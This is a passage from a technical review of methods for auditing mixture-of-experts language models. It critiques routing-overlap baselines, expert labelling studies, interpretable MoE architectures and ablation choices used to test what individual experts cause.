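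Uniform random routing is also a weak baseline. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scored every neuron in the experts of six models by the size of its contribution, including the routing weight, and selected the top 6.25% for each kind of text. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, two samples of the same kind of text produced sets that overlapped by 66%. Sets chosen at random would overlap by about 6%, but the expected overlap rises to 38% if the number of selected neurons in each expert is held fixed and only the choice within each expert is random. More than half of the observed overlap could therefore come from the two samples using the same experts.

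The chance baseline can approach 1. If a router picks 8 of 128 experts at random for each token, and a set contains every expert that ran at least once, the sets from two samples of only 100 tokens would have a Jaccard overlap above 0.99. ElKady and colleagues found an overlap of 0.97 between video topics but give no chance baseline, so that figure alone is weak evidence that early layers ignore the topic.

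### CommitteeAudit

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that a small group of experts receives most of the routing weight in every subject. They call this group a standing committee and identify it with a method called CommitteeAudit. They tested OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has two shared experts in addition to its routed ones. The inputs came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains, such as mathematics, humanities, and business and law.

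For each layer and domain, they averaged the routing weights over the questions and took the k experts with the highest averages, where k is the number of experts the model runs per token. They then compared these sets across domains.

| Model | Experts run / available | Mean Jaccard | Lowest Jaccard | Jaccard for random sets | Gini | Gini if k experts share all weight equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
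| OLMoE | 8 / 64 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.896 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 / 64 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.921 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 / 128 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.947 | 0.938 |

An overlap of 0.87 means that two domains typically share seven or eight of their top eight experts, which chance cannot explain. The Gini coefficients, which Wang and colleagues read as a sign of extreme concentration that grows with the number of experts, add much less. If the same k of the E experts shared all the weight equally, the coefficient would be 1 − k/E, which is close to every value they report and also grows with E.

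To form a committee, they kept the experts that appeared in the top k in more than 80% of domains. They calculated each one's average rank and how much its rank varied between domains. An expert joined the committee unless another candidate did at least as well on both measures and better on one. The committees they highlight have two to five members, but many in their full results have only one. The largest share of routing weight was 70.5%, for four experts in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. This is only slightly more than the 66.7% that four experts would receive if they always ran with equal weights, because the model runs six experts per token.

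The selection rule also keeps committees small. If eight candidates had average ranks and variances that were unrelated to each other, about 2.7 would pass on average (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8). This number depends on the number of candidates, which k limits, not on the size of the pool, so it is unsurprising that committees stayed small when the pool grew from 64 to 128 experts.

Wang and colleagues also varied k in OLMoE and measured what share of the committee members found at k = 8 remained. It was 39% at k = 6, 17% at k = 4, and below 30% at both k = 12 and k = 16. They conclude that the core can partly reorganise. A less generous reading is that most of the membership depends on the k chosen for the audit.

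### The masking test

Wang and colleagues did intervene in one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They suppressed the routing weights of the committee in one layer at a time, rescaled the remaining weights and ran MMLU again. The table shows three of the 11 layers they tested.

| Masked layer | Committee size | Committee's share of routing weight | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 39% | 58% | 3% |
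| 2 | 3 | 52% | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| 10 | 1 | 24% | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| 26 | 2 | 35% | 3% | 59% | 38% |

These are large effects, especially in layer 10, where the committee is a single expert. But MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would give 25% correct. In these three layers, the masked model did worse than that even on the questions it answered. Masking may have disrupted how the model writes its answers as well as its knowledge.

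The test also has no control group. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare committees with random experts or with other experts that run equally often. If removing any expert with a quarter of the routing weight did the same damage, the result would show only that the model needs its heavily used experts.

### How an audit can create apparent sharing

CommitteeAudit records the router's output at the last token of each input by default. Exam prompts often end with the same words, such as "Answer:". If these did too, the audit compared the routing of the same token in the same role nine times, and a high overlap would be weak evidence about how the model handles mathematics or law. It would also explain why eight of OLMoE's 64 experts received nearly all the weight, which would be odd on ordinary text because OLMoE's developers trained it to spread tokens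 across experts.

Wang and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation. They ran the same analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 samples of web text in ten languages. These samples have no common ending, but the analysis again found committees of one to four experts, with between 12% and 66% of the routing weight. However, in the 14 layers for which they list committees on both datasets, only 8 of the 32 experts from the MMLU committees reappear. About one would reappear by chance, so some experts seem to be in general use, but the committees vary much more across datasets than across exam subjects.

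Averaging over a domain can produce sharing even when the auditor logs every token. Suppose a layer runs two experts per token with equal weights. In legal text, 70% of tokens are common words that go to experts 1 and 2, and the other 30% are legal terms that go to experts 3 and 4. Medical text is the same except that its special terms go to experts 5 and 6. The average weights are then:

| Text | Experts 1 and 2 | Experts 3 and 4 | Experts 5 and 6 |
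|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.35 each | 0.15 each | 0 |
| Medical | 0.35 each | 0 | 0.15 each |

The top two experts are the same for both kinds of text, so the Jaccard overlap is 1. If the auditor compares all the experts that each kind of text reached, the overlap is 2/6 ≈ 0.33. Both numbers are correct, but the first does not show that experts 3 to 6 are specialists.

Something like this may well happen in real models. Wang and colleagues found that words such as "the", "Which" and "Suppose" went to the same committee members across domains, while technical terms were spread over many experts. They suggest that the committee controls reasoning and grammar. A simpler explanation is that routers respond partly to the token itself. Lasy and colleagues predicted routing using only a record of which experts each token usually goes to. These predictions had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy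 where 1 is perfect) of 0.56 in one layer of OLMoE and 0.30 in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Predictions from sparse autoencoder features, which also reflect context, scored 0.74 and 0.73.

Zhou and colleagues measured how such choices affect overlap, though between neurons rather than whole experts. When they counted only the few tokens that occurred in every kind of text, the overlap between different kinds in OLMoE rose from 24% to 48%. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the overlap between subjects was 14% for free-form text and 18% for multiple-choice questions. An audit that uses common tokens from multiple-choice questions would therefore tend to show more sharing than one that uses all the tokens of varied documents. Even on the common tokens, two samples of the same kind of text overlapped far more than samples of different kinds, so context also affects which neurons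 matter.

### Studies that find specialists

Zhou and colleagues also looked for specialised experts in models including Qwen3-30B-A3B and a version of OLMoE. For each kind of text, they used half of the documents to find experts with an unusually large share of the neurons that mattered only for that kind of text. They then measured routing on the other half.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, these experts made up 16% of a layer on average. They received 40% of the routing assignments from their own kind of text and 14% of those from other kinds. In OLMoE the figures were 30% and 17%. The difference was much smaller in Qwen1.5-MoE, at 27% and 23%. The researchers chose the experts using one set of documents and measured the routing on another, so these differences are unlikely to result from how the experts were selected.

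This is compatible with the overlap of 0.87 that Wang and colleagues found in the same model. As in the example with legal and medical text, a few experts can have the highest averages in every domain while others respond mainly to one domain. The title *The Illusion of Specialization* overstates what the measurements show, because comparing top-k sets cannot detect specialists outside the top k.

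An expert can prefer a subject without handling only that subject. Lasy and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal text and code, through gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, they divided each source's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. A few experts had ratios far above 1 for some sources, such as code from GitHub, but most ratios were close to 1. If each source had its own experts, most ratios would be near zero and a few would be very high. Lasy and colleagues add that earlier studies of experts for a particular language or task show only that an expert takes part in processing it. An expert that often runs on Spanish text may still process mostly other text.

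The choice of languages to compare also affects which experts count as exclusive to one language. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) calls an expert exclusive to a language if that language dominates the expert's routing frequencies across all the languages in the study. An expert that runs equally often on Spanish and Portuguese could count as exclusive to Spanish in a study that left Portuguese out.

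### How much text is enough

If an expert runs on one token in 10,000, the probability that it never appears in n independent tokens is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. This falls to 0.05 at about 30,000 tokens, which gives a 95% chance of seeing the expert at least once.

Observing a single input that reaches an expert tests very little of the expert's behaviour. By the same equation, if an auditor observes no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that the model fails on fewer than 1% of the inputs that use this expert, the auditor needs about 300 such inputs without a failure. If one token in 10,000 reaches the expert, finding them takes around 3 million tokens.

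Both calculations assume independent tokens, but tokens from one document share a subject, a language and often a format. If the expert runs in only one document in 500 and handles 5% of the tokens there, its overall rate is still one token in 10,000. With documents of 1,000 tokens each, a sample of 30,000 tokens contains 30 documents, and the chance that any of them uses the expert is only about 6%. A 95% chance requires about 1,500 documents, or 1.5 million tokens, which is 50 times the original estimate.

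For the same reason, the margin of error on a routing statistic should come from resampling whole documents. Zhou and colleagues did this with 64 documents for each kind of text. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they estimated the difference between 40% and 14% as 26 percentage points, with an interval from 24.8 to 27.2. This interval covers variation among documents like the ones they used, but does not account for kinds of text they left out.

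Even a varied sample does not show what every neuron does. In two of their other models, 59,093 of the 5.2 million neurons in the routed experts contributed nothing on any of the 1,152 documents. An auditor cannot tell whether these neurons are useless or respond to something the documents did not contain.

A coverage claim also has to count each layer's experts separately, because expert 40 in one layer is unrelated to expert 40 in the next. ElKady and colleagues report that every one of Qwen3-Omni's 128 experts ran at least once somewhere in its 48 layers, but the model has 128 experts in each layer, or 6,144 in total. They also found small groups of inactive experts in some layers, so part of the model went untested.

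With enough text and suitable baselines, a routing map shows the auditor where to look. Experts that receive far more of one kind of text than the base rate are worth studying more closely, as are those that run more often on harmful prompts. The auditor needs new prompts to reach experts that rarely ran, and tokens with routing margins near zero are worth testing again with slightly different wording. The map cannot show what any expert does. An expert that receives mostly medical text might supply facts about drugs or merely handle Latin word endings, and its routing record could be the same in either case. Interventions are also needed to test whether heavily used experts matter more.

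## Describing what an expert does

A routing record lists the tokens an expert received, but the auditor still has to work out what those tokens have in common. An auditor could do this for one expert by reading examples. OLMoE, a small model by current standards, has 1,024 experts, so researchers use language models to write and test the descriptions.

### How automatic labelling works

The usual procedure has four steps.

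1. Run a large body of text through the model and choose passages in which the expert was active, marking the relevant tokens.
2. Show these passages to a language model, the explainer, which writes a description of what the expert does. This description is the expert's label.
3. Show the label to another language model, the scorer, together with new passages. The expert was active in some of them and inactive in the rest, and the scorer has to tell which from the label.
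4. Compare the scorer's answers with the routing record.

Researchers usually report the result as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of passages marked "active" by the scorer in which the expert really was active. Recall is the share of the truly active passages that the scorer found. F1 is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is low if either of them is low.

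Herbst and colleagues describe one failure in which a label was accurate but incomplete. Their explainer labelled an expert in layer 11 of OLMoE as completing common abbreviations, because the expert responded to the "i" in "i.e." in 11 of the 20 example passages. The scorer found only three of the ten active passages but produced no false positives, so precision was 1.0, recall was 0.3 and F1 was 0.46. The label left out the passages in which the expert helped to complete "Answers", "jungle", file paths and web addresses.

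### Evidence that experts perform narrow tasks

In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Herbst and colleagues began with the neurons inside experts. They used sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a concept from only k neurons. The concept might be "this token is a verb" or "this token is inside a fraction" in the typesetting system LaTeX. They picked the k neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with the concept and tokens without it. If the classifier works well with k = 1, a single neuron is enough to identify the concept, but if it needs dozens, the model has spread the concept across many neurons.

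Researchers tested 12 models, six dense and six MoE, on 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, programming and the surface form of text, such as capital letters. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them with the concept. They tried every layer, and every expert in the MoE models, and kept the best result. When only one neuron was used to detect a concept, the MoE models often scored nearly as well as with many, while the dense models did much worse. The advantage was larger in models that run a smaller fraction of their experts. OLMoE did better than a dense model from the same family that uses about seven times as many parameters per token.

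The comparison favours MoE models for reasons largely unrelated to how clean their neurons are. It keeps only the best result, which tends to be higher when there are more neurons to test, and OLMoE has about 1.05 million expert neurons against 352,000 in the dense model. Herbst and colleagues also tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it, and they describe no step that restores the even split. If 90% of the tokens reaching an expert were verbs, a classifier that always answered "verb" would score 0.95 without using any neuron. The basic finding could well hold after correcting for both problems, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Probing also shows only that some neuron in an expert detects the concept, and the expert's other neurons may do unrelated things.

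Herbst and colleagues then labelled all of the nearly 1,100 experts in 14 layers of three models. They took one random sequence of 32 tokens from each document until they had processed two million tokens. For each expert, they ranked the sequences by the highest value of g‖E(x)‖, the length of the expert's weighted output, on any token. They kept the top 40 sequences, showed 20 to the explainer and 10 to the scorer, and added 10 sequences in which other experts in the layer were active.

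The explainer also received the three tokens that the expert promoted most strongly at each peak. The researchers found these tokens with the logit lens, which multiplies an expert's output by the model's final matrix to calculate which next tokens that output makes more likely.

Most labels scored above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often scored above 0.9. Many labels describe an operation on text. An expert in layer 15 of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, and one in layer 14 completes terms from role-playing games, for example by linking "DR" with "Damage Reduction". Herbst and colleagues conclude that each expert performs a narrow task, rather than covering a broad subject such as biology or simply reacting to particular tokens.

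They also tested whether the labels describe an effect the experts have. They gave a language model only an expert's label and had it write sentences containing a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". They did this for 30 OLMoE experts, using 20 sentences for each, and checked the sentences by hand. They then ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much each one's output directly raised the target word's score. In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or at least in the top eight. The labelled expert usually did not run on control sentences, which the language model had written for other experts in the same layer.

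This is stronger evidence than the F1 scores because the sentences were new and came only from the label. Two of the figures are weaker evidence than they look, though. OLMoE runs eight experts per token, so any expert that runs and raises the target's score at all is automatically in the top eight. The labelled expert was idle on 80% of the control sentences, but the average OLMoE expert is idle on 87.5% of all tokens. The support for the labels comes from the contrast between the two sets of sentences. The ranking also counts only an expert's direct effect on the output, and the researchers did not test whether the model depends on the expert by removing it.

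### Evidence that experts have several unrelated roles

Lasy and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *RouterInterp*. Text contains far more fine-grained topics and patterns than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. Under what they call the domain specialisation hypothesis, the topics that share an expert are similar, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery. They propose instead that these topics are unrelated, which they call the superposed specialisation hypothesis. The name comes from superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons.

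One of their two arguments for expecting this is that concepts sharing neurons interfere only when both are present. Text about bruises rarely mentions resistors, so one expert can handle both with little confusion. Bruises and blisters appear together much more often, so it is safer to give them to different experts.

The other argument concerns load balancing. A small training batch covers only a few subjects, but the balancing term pushes the router to spread the batch's tokens over all the experts. Tokens on one subject therefore go to many experts, and over training each expert receives fragments of many subjects. This argument holds only if batches are small. Lasy and colleagues themselves report that OLMoE's batches contained four million tokens, enough to cover a great many subjects, so for that model the argument works only if training balanced the load within smaller groups of tokens.

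To test the hypothesis, the researchers used SAE features as stand-ins for fine-grained topics. For each expert, they estimated how much each feature raised the routing margin and selected the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose that expert. A language model described each feature, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert covered a single domain, all 20 of its features should fall into one cluster. If the features were scattered at random, they would occupy 16.6 clusters on average. Experts averaged 10.8 clusters in layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b.

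These figures are closer to random scatter than to a single domain, but a count of clusters ignores how many features fall in each. An expert with ten features in a law cluster and one stray feature in each of ten other clusters would also score 11. Expecting a domain to fit in one cluster is also strict, because a subject as broad as medicine could easily fill several of the 50. The result is good evidence against experts with a single coherent subject, but it doesn't exclude experts with one main role and many small ones.

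Lasy and colleagues chose one expert at random, Expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, to show what a mixed expert looks like. It responds to:

- words for injuries, such as "bruised" and "blister";
- code, mathematical notation and legal citations;
- the last parts of brand names;
- electronic components, such as diodes and resistors.

An auditor who tested it only on hospital notes would probably label it a medical expert.

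RouterInterp uses 45 features to label each expert. For each feature, the explainer receives passages where the feature is active, including some where the expert runs and some where it does not. Comparing them helps identify the context that affects routing. The explainer merges features that show the same pattern and describes each distinct role. Using more features improves the labels but makes them longer. Going from 25 to 45 features added about 90 tokens to the average label and only 0.03 to its score.

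The scorer then judged 15 active and 85 inactive passages for each expert. RouterInterp's labels had an average F1 of 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. Lasy and colleagues ran the same test on Herbst and colleagues' labelling method, which scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. Listing the 100 tokens that most often go to each expert, without using a language model, scored higher on OLMoE, at 0.34. Nearly a fifth of the labels from Herbst and colleagues' method scored zero on OLMoE because they were too narrow.

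RouterInterp's labels are clearly better, but an auditor could not rely on them to predict routing. In one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, average precision was 0.47 and average recall was 0.64. At those rates, if 15 of 100 passages were active, the scorer would find about 10 of them and wrongly mark about 11 others. Two people who judged 150 of the examples agreed with each other 81% of the time and with the scorer 86% of the time. This suggests that the labels are often vague, and that a poor scorer is probably not the main cause of the errors.

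### Why the same method scores 0.8 in one test and 0.3 in another

The share of active passages in a test strongly affects F1. Herbst and colleagues used ten active and ten inactive passages. A scorer that always answered "active" would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Lasy and colleagues point out that the same strategy scores only 0.26 when 15% of the passages are active.

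The table adds a label with which the scorer finds 80% of the active passages and wrongly marks 20% of the inactive ones as active. The last row uses the rate for an average expert in Kimi K3, which runs 16 of 896 experts per token.

| Share of active passages | F1 for always answering "active" | F1 for the 80%/20% label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 15% | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| 1.8% | 0.04 | 0.13 |

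The label is equally informative in every row, but changing the balance lowers its score from 0.80 to 0.55. Balance could therefore account for about half of the gap between the 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues reported and the 0.31 that Lasy and colleagues measured on OLMoE.

Much of the rest probably comes from the choice of passages. Herbst and colleagues drew both their test passages and the passages shown to the explainer from the same 40 sequences, the ones that activated the expert most strongly out of about 62,500. Their test therefore measured how well a label describes an expert at its most active. Lasy and colleagues counted a passage as active if the router sent the expert any token in it, even if the expert then did very little. Their scorer was also stricter, because it rejected passages that contained a similar token but did not match the context. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge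 that, for these reasons, the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

### What the two studies disagree about

Much of the disagreement goes away if each conclusion is limited to what the study measured. For example, if traffic is balanced, OLMoE's role-playing-game expert processes 12.5% of all tokens, or 250,000 of the two million in Herbst and colleagues' sample. Suppose that 0.1% of the text, or 2,000 tokens, was about role-playing games. Even if all of them went to this expert, they would make up less than 1% of its traffic. The label may well describe the expert's strongest effect correctly and still leave out almost everything else it processes.

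Herbst and colleagues' own measurements fit this reading. They calculated their specialisation score, which has a maximum of 1, over clusters of related tokens. With 5,000 clusters, the tokens that the role-playing-game expert received scored only 0.10, and most were common words such as "and" and "of". The tokens it promoted scored 0.42.

Experts in the late layers looked much more distinctive with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks. But an expert with five unrelated narrow roles would show the same pattern, because its five small clusters would stand out among 5,000 but might be spread evenly over 10 broad ones.

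Herbst and colleagues' results on neurons are also compatible with mixed experts. An OLMoE expert contains 1,024 neurons, and one could respond only to injuries while another responds only to resistors. Each neuron would then be monosemantic, but the expert would not be. To conclude from monosemantic neurons that experts are coherent, Herbst and colleagues rely on the further premise that the router sends each expert a related family of tokens, which Lasy and colleagues dispute.

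The two explainers also had different instructions. Herbst and colleagues asked theirs for a single hypothesis of 3 to 12 words describing what the examples had in common. Lasy and colleagues told theirs not to force unrelated roles into one summary. Each instruction favours its study's conclusion. Even so, some of the labels in Herbst and colleagues' appendix join roles with no obvious connection. For example, one expert in ERNIE-4.5, another of their three models, responds mainly to the word "for" and to digits in mathematical expressions.

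Lasy and colleagues' method has the opposite weakness, because sorting features by subject can split one task across several clusters. Closing a bracket is much the same operation in a LaTeX formula, a Python program and a web page, but descriptions of those three contexts could easily end up in different clusters. Lasy and colleagues raise a related possibility, that experts may group inputs that need similar processing, but leave it for future work.

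Herbst and colleagues give good evidence that a short phrase can describe what most experts do when they are most active. Lasy and colleagues give good evidence that no single subject predicts when the router will choose an expert. Neither study shows what an expert contributes on the ordinary tokens that make up most of its input.

To test whether an expert performs one narrow task or has several superposed roles, a researcher could take a random sample of the tokens it received and sort them by role. Summing g‖E(x)‖, the gate weight times the norm of the expert's output, over the tokens in each role would give that role's share of the expert's total output. The logit lens would show which tokens the expert promotes in each role. If the expert performs one narrow task, either one role should account for most of the output, or the expert should promote the same kind of token in every role.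 If it has superposed roles, several should have a substantial share, and the expert should promote different tokens in each. Disabling the expert on one role at a time would then show how many of the roles the model depends on.

Until someone runs such a test, an auditor should assume that an expert has several roles. If that is wrong, the auditor wastes some effort looking for roles that don't exist, whereas an auditor who wrongly assumes a single role may approve changes to an expert without knowing what else they affect.

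Single experts may also be the wrong thing to label. Lasy and colleagues suggest that the set of experts selected for a token, or the sequence of experts it passes through across layers, may be easier to interpret. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) states this position in its title. OLMoE has around 10¹⁵⁴ possible paths, though, so an auditor could label only the most common ones.

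### Models built to be readable

If experts have mixed roles because there are too few of them, a developer could try using many more. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) presents a design with 262,144 experts in each layer, almost 300 times as many as in Kimi K3. Storing so many separate networks would be impractical, so the design builds each expert by combining two shared parts, one from each of two lists of 512. This gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts, and the number of parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts. According to an explanation on the forum LessWrong, the aim is for individual experts to learn specific things, such as Python programming or facts about biology.

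*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoE-X, a model designed to have readable neurons. The researchers treat an MoE layer as one very wide network in which few neurons are active at a time. Each expert uses the ReLU function, which turns every negative value into zero. In their tests, this reduced the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166.

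Their router also favours the experts that will have the fewest active neurons. Counting active neurons directly would require running every expert, so the router estimates the number. If an expert's weights resemble random draws from a normal distribution, the inputs to its neurons are roughly normal too, with some mean μ and standard deviation σ. About D × Φ(μ/σ) of its D neurons will then be active, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The router can calculate μ and σ with little computation from summary statistics of the weights. In tests, its scores tracked the true counts closely.

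To measure readability, Yang and colleagues trained small models on chess games written as text. Chess is convenient because the board position provides a known set of facts that neurons might represent. They measured coverage, which is the average F1 of the best neuron for each fact about the board, and reconstruction, which is how much of the position an observer could recover from the neurons. All the models used the same number of parameters per token.

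| Model | Prediction loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary MoE | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Monet, version 1 | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, version 2 | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

An ordinary MoE achieves nearly all of MoE-X's gain in coverage. The gain in reconstruction comes mostly from ReLU, which by itself raised the score from 0.734 to 0.829. The special router added only about 0.01.

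Monet predicted moves as well as the others but was less readable than even the dense model. Yang and colleagues suggest that building experts from shared parts ties their routing scores together, so they cannot specialise independently. This is one test, by the developers of a competing design, on small models trained only on chess. But it shows that adding experts isn't enough to make a model readable by every measure.

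Yang and colleagues compared MoE-X with a standard MoE model on ordinary text, at two sizes and on four datasets. MoE-X had lower perplexity in three of the eight comparisons and higher perplexity in five, ranging from 4% lower to 9% higher. It had lower perplexity than dense GPT-2 models in all eight, but it also used more parameters per token. The loss in performance therefore looks small, at least in models of this size. The result may not carry over to Kimi K3, which uses almost 200 times as many parameters per token as the larger MoE-X.

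MoE-X had only eight experts per layer, but its readable units are neurons, so an auditor would still have to label thousands of them in each layer. Lasy and colleagues object that MoE-X needs more experts than is efficient or usual, but this objection applies better to Monet.

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii (2026) makes each expert as simple as possible. A "rank-1" expert reads one direction in the residual stream and writes one fixed vector, scaled up or down. A single direction can respond to several unrelated concepts, just as a single neuron can, so Ternovtsii overstates the case by calling these experts monosemantic by construction.

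The interventions in the same work are more persuasive. Steering the model towards an expert labelled "temporal" raised the probability of time-related words by a median of 321% across 44 prompts, and suppressing a "geographic" expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23%. These results support the labels as descriptions of something the experts do, but don't rule out other functions.

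### A procedure for reliable labels

Few auditors can choose the architecture of the model they examine. For an ordinary MoE model, they can still make labels much more reliable by changing how they choose and test examples.

1. Draw examples at random from all the tokens that the expert received, taking them from many documents, and keep the strongest examples as a separate set. Yang and colleagues offer a good compromise for labelling neurons. They took equal numbers of test passages from each tenth of the activation range, so weak activity counted as much as strong.

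2. Let the explainer list several roles, and show it near misses. The most useful are passages with the same word or SAE feature that the router sent elsewhere.

3. Score the label on new documents, with active tokens as common as they are in real use. That means about 12.5% for OLMoE and 1.8% for Kimi K3, adjusted for the expert's own traffic. Report precision and recall separately, next to the score for always answering "active".

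4. Repeat the scoring with the label of another expert from the same layer. Herbst and colleagues' labels for layer 4 of ERNIE-4.5 include many variations on "word fragments in technical terms and proper nouns". If a neighbour's label scores just as well, the label does not distinguish this expert from the others.

5. Collect the active tokens that the label missed and label them as a new group. Repeat this until the remaining tokens show no pattern. With 300 tokens from different documents, the auditor has a 95% chance of seeing a role that accounts for 1% of the expert's traffic.

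6. Record how much of the expert's traffic and total output each role covers. "Closes LaTeX brackets, 4% of tokens and 30% of output, remainder unexplained" is far more useful to the next auditor than "LaTeX expert".

7. Write new prompts from the label alone and check that the expert runs on them. Then disable the expert and see whether the behaviour changes.

Scoring every expert in Kimi K3 on just 100 passages would require 8.2 million judgements, and at an activation rate of 1.8%, each expert would be active in only about two of those passages. An auditor of a large model would do better to thoroughly label the few hundred experts that matter most to the claim under audit and report the rest as unlabelled.

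## Testing what experts cause, singly and together

An auditor can ablate an expert in several ways, and each one answers a different question about it.

### Choices in an ablation

In the layer with four experts, experts 1 and 2 run with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Suppose that at one coordinate expert 1 outputs 1, expert 2 outputs 5, and expert 3 would output −5 if it ran. The layer's value there is 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 5 = 2.08. Suppose also that expert 2 outputs 4 on average and 2 on another token picked at random.

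| What the auditor does to expert 2 | Layer's value | Question this answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sets its output to zero | 0.73 | What does its whole contribution do? |
| Sets its output to zero and rescales expert 1's weight to 1 | 1.00 | How well does expert 1 manage alone? |
| Substitutes its average output | 1.81 | What does its response to this particular token add? |
| Substitutes its output on another token | 1.27 | The same, using an output the expert really produces |
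| Bars the router from choosing it | 0.28 | How well does the layer work with the next-best expert? |

Setting an expert's output to zero is the simplest method, but it can exaggerate the expert's importance. If the expert adds nearly the same vector on every token, later layers may depend on that constant, and removing it does damage unrelated to the token. Substituting the expert's average output keeps the constant, but the average may be a value the expert never produces, such as 0 for an expert that outputs 3 and −3 equally often. Resampling the output from other tokens avoids this problem, but the auditor has to repeat it many times, and the borrowed output may introduce false information about the subject of the text. Preventing the router from choosing the expert is the right test for a developer who wants to delete it, because the router in the deployed model would also choose a replacement.

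The auditor also has to choose at which tokens to intervene. Removing an expert at one token tests whether the model's output depends on it there, while removing it at every token tests whether the output depends on it at all and also captures damage that builds up over a passage.

The last choice is what to measure. Loss on a token, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. An increase of 0.01 nats means p fell by about 1%, and an increase of 0.40 means it fell by a third. Loss picks up small effects on any text, but most of the text may be unrelated to the claim under audit. Task accuracy tests whether the model can still do something useful, but it may not change until the damage is large enough to alter an answer. For a safety claim, the closest measure is the behaviour itself, such as how often the shop's system refuses to give out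 an address. Measuring this requires many complete replies.

### Can routing statistics replace the experiment?

Ablating every expert is expensive. Developers who delete experts to make a model smaller, which they call pruning, often rank the experts by statistics from a routing log instead. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether such statistics predict what happens when an expert is missing. They used four:

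- how often the expert runs;
- the average size of its output;
- its average routing weight when it runs;
- the standard deviation of its activations.

At each token position, they ranked the experts that the router had selected by one of these statistics. They set the output of the highest-ranked expert to zero, measured the increase in loss on the next token, and then did the same for the lowest-ranked expert alone. If the statistic predicts how much an expert matters to the output, removing the highest-ranked expert should increase the loss more. They repeated this at 200 positions in Wikipedia text for each statistic, in five layers each of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which gave 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model. They never removed shared experts.

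They reported the results as Cohen's d, here the average difference in damage divided by the standard deviation of the differences. All 60 values were below 0.23, and none passed both of the study's significance tests after correction for multiple comparisons. If the differences were normally distributed, a d of 0.23 would mean that the higher-ranked expert mattered more at 59% of positions, compared with 50% if experts were ranked at random.

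As a control, Engmann and colleagues ranked the experts by their routing weights on the token instead of by their average weights over the corpus. They found an effect in one of 15 cases, the last layer of OLMoE (d = 0.231, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.37). They take this as evidence that their method could have detected an effect in the other cases if there had been one.

The control is weaker than they suggest. The largest value for the four statistics was 0.222, in the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.36. They dismissed it as noise because it passed a t-test but not a Wilcoxon test, which is less sensitive to extreme values. The control also passed the t-test, but its Wilcoxon p-value was 0.019, above the corrected threshold of 0.01, so by the same standard it would count as noise too.

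They also describe the signs of the effects as inconsistent, as chance would produce, but 44 of the 60 values are positive. For the average size of an expert's output, 14 of 15 are positive, which would happen by chance about once in 2,000 tries. There is probably a weak relationship, but the average d for that statistic is only about 0.06, far too small to help anyone choose which expert to remove.

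Engmann and colleagues conclude from this null result only that no statistic was reliably useful. Each interval extends about 0.14 on either side of the estimate, so some effects could be above zero. They removed one expert at one position, whereas pruning removes many experts everywhere and then retrains the model, so pruning may still work, though not because the statistics identify which experts matter for each token. All three models run between 6.7% and 12.5% of their routed experts on each token, and the result may not hold for a model such as Mixtral, which runs a quarter.

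The test also leaves out the most obvious reason why heavily used experts might matter, which is that they handle more tokens, because it compares experts running on the same token. Suppose removing either of two experts raises the loss by 0.01 nats on each token it handles, but one runs on 30% of tokens and the other on 1%. Removing the busier one everywhere would raise the total loss 30 times as much, even though the two are equally important on any token they share.

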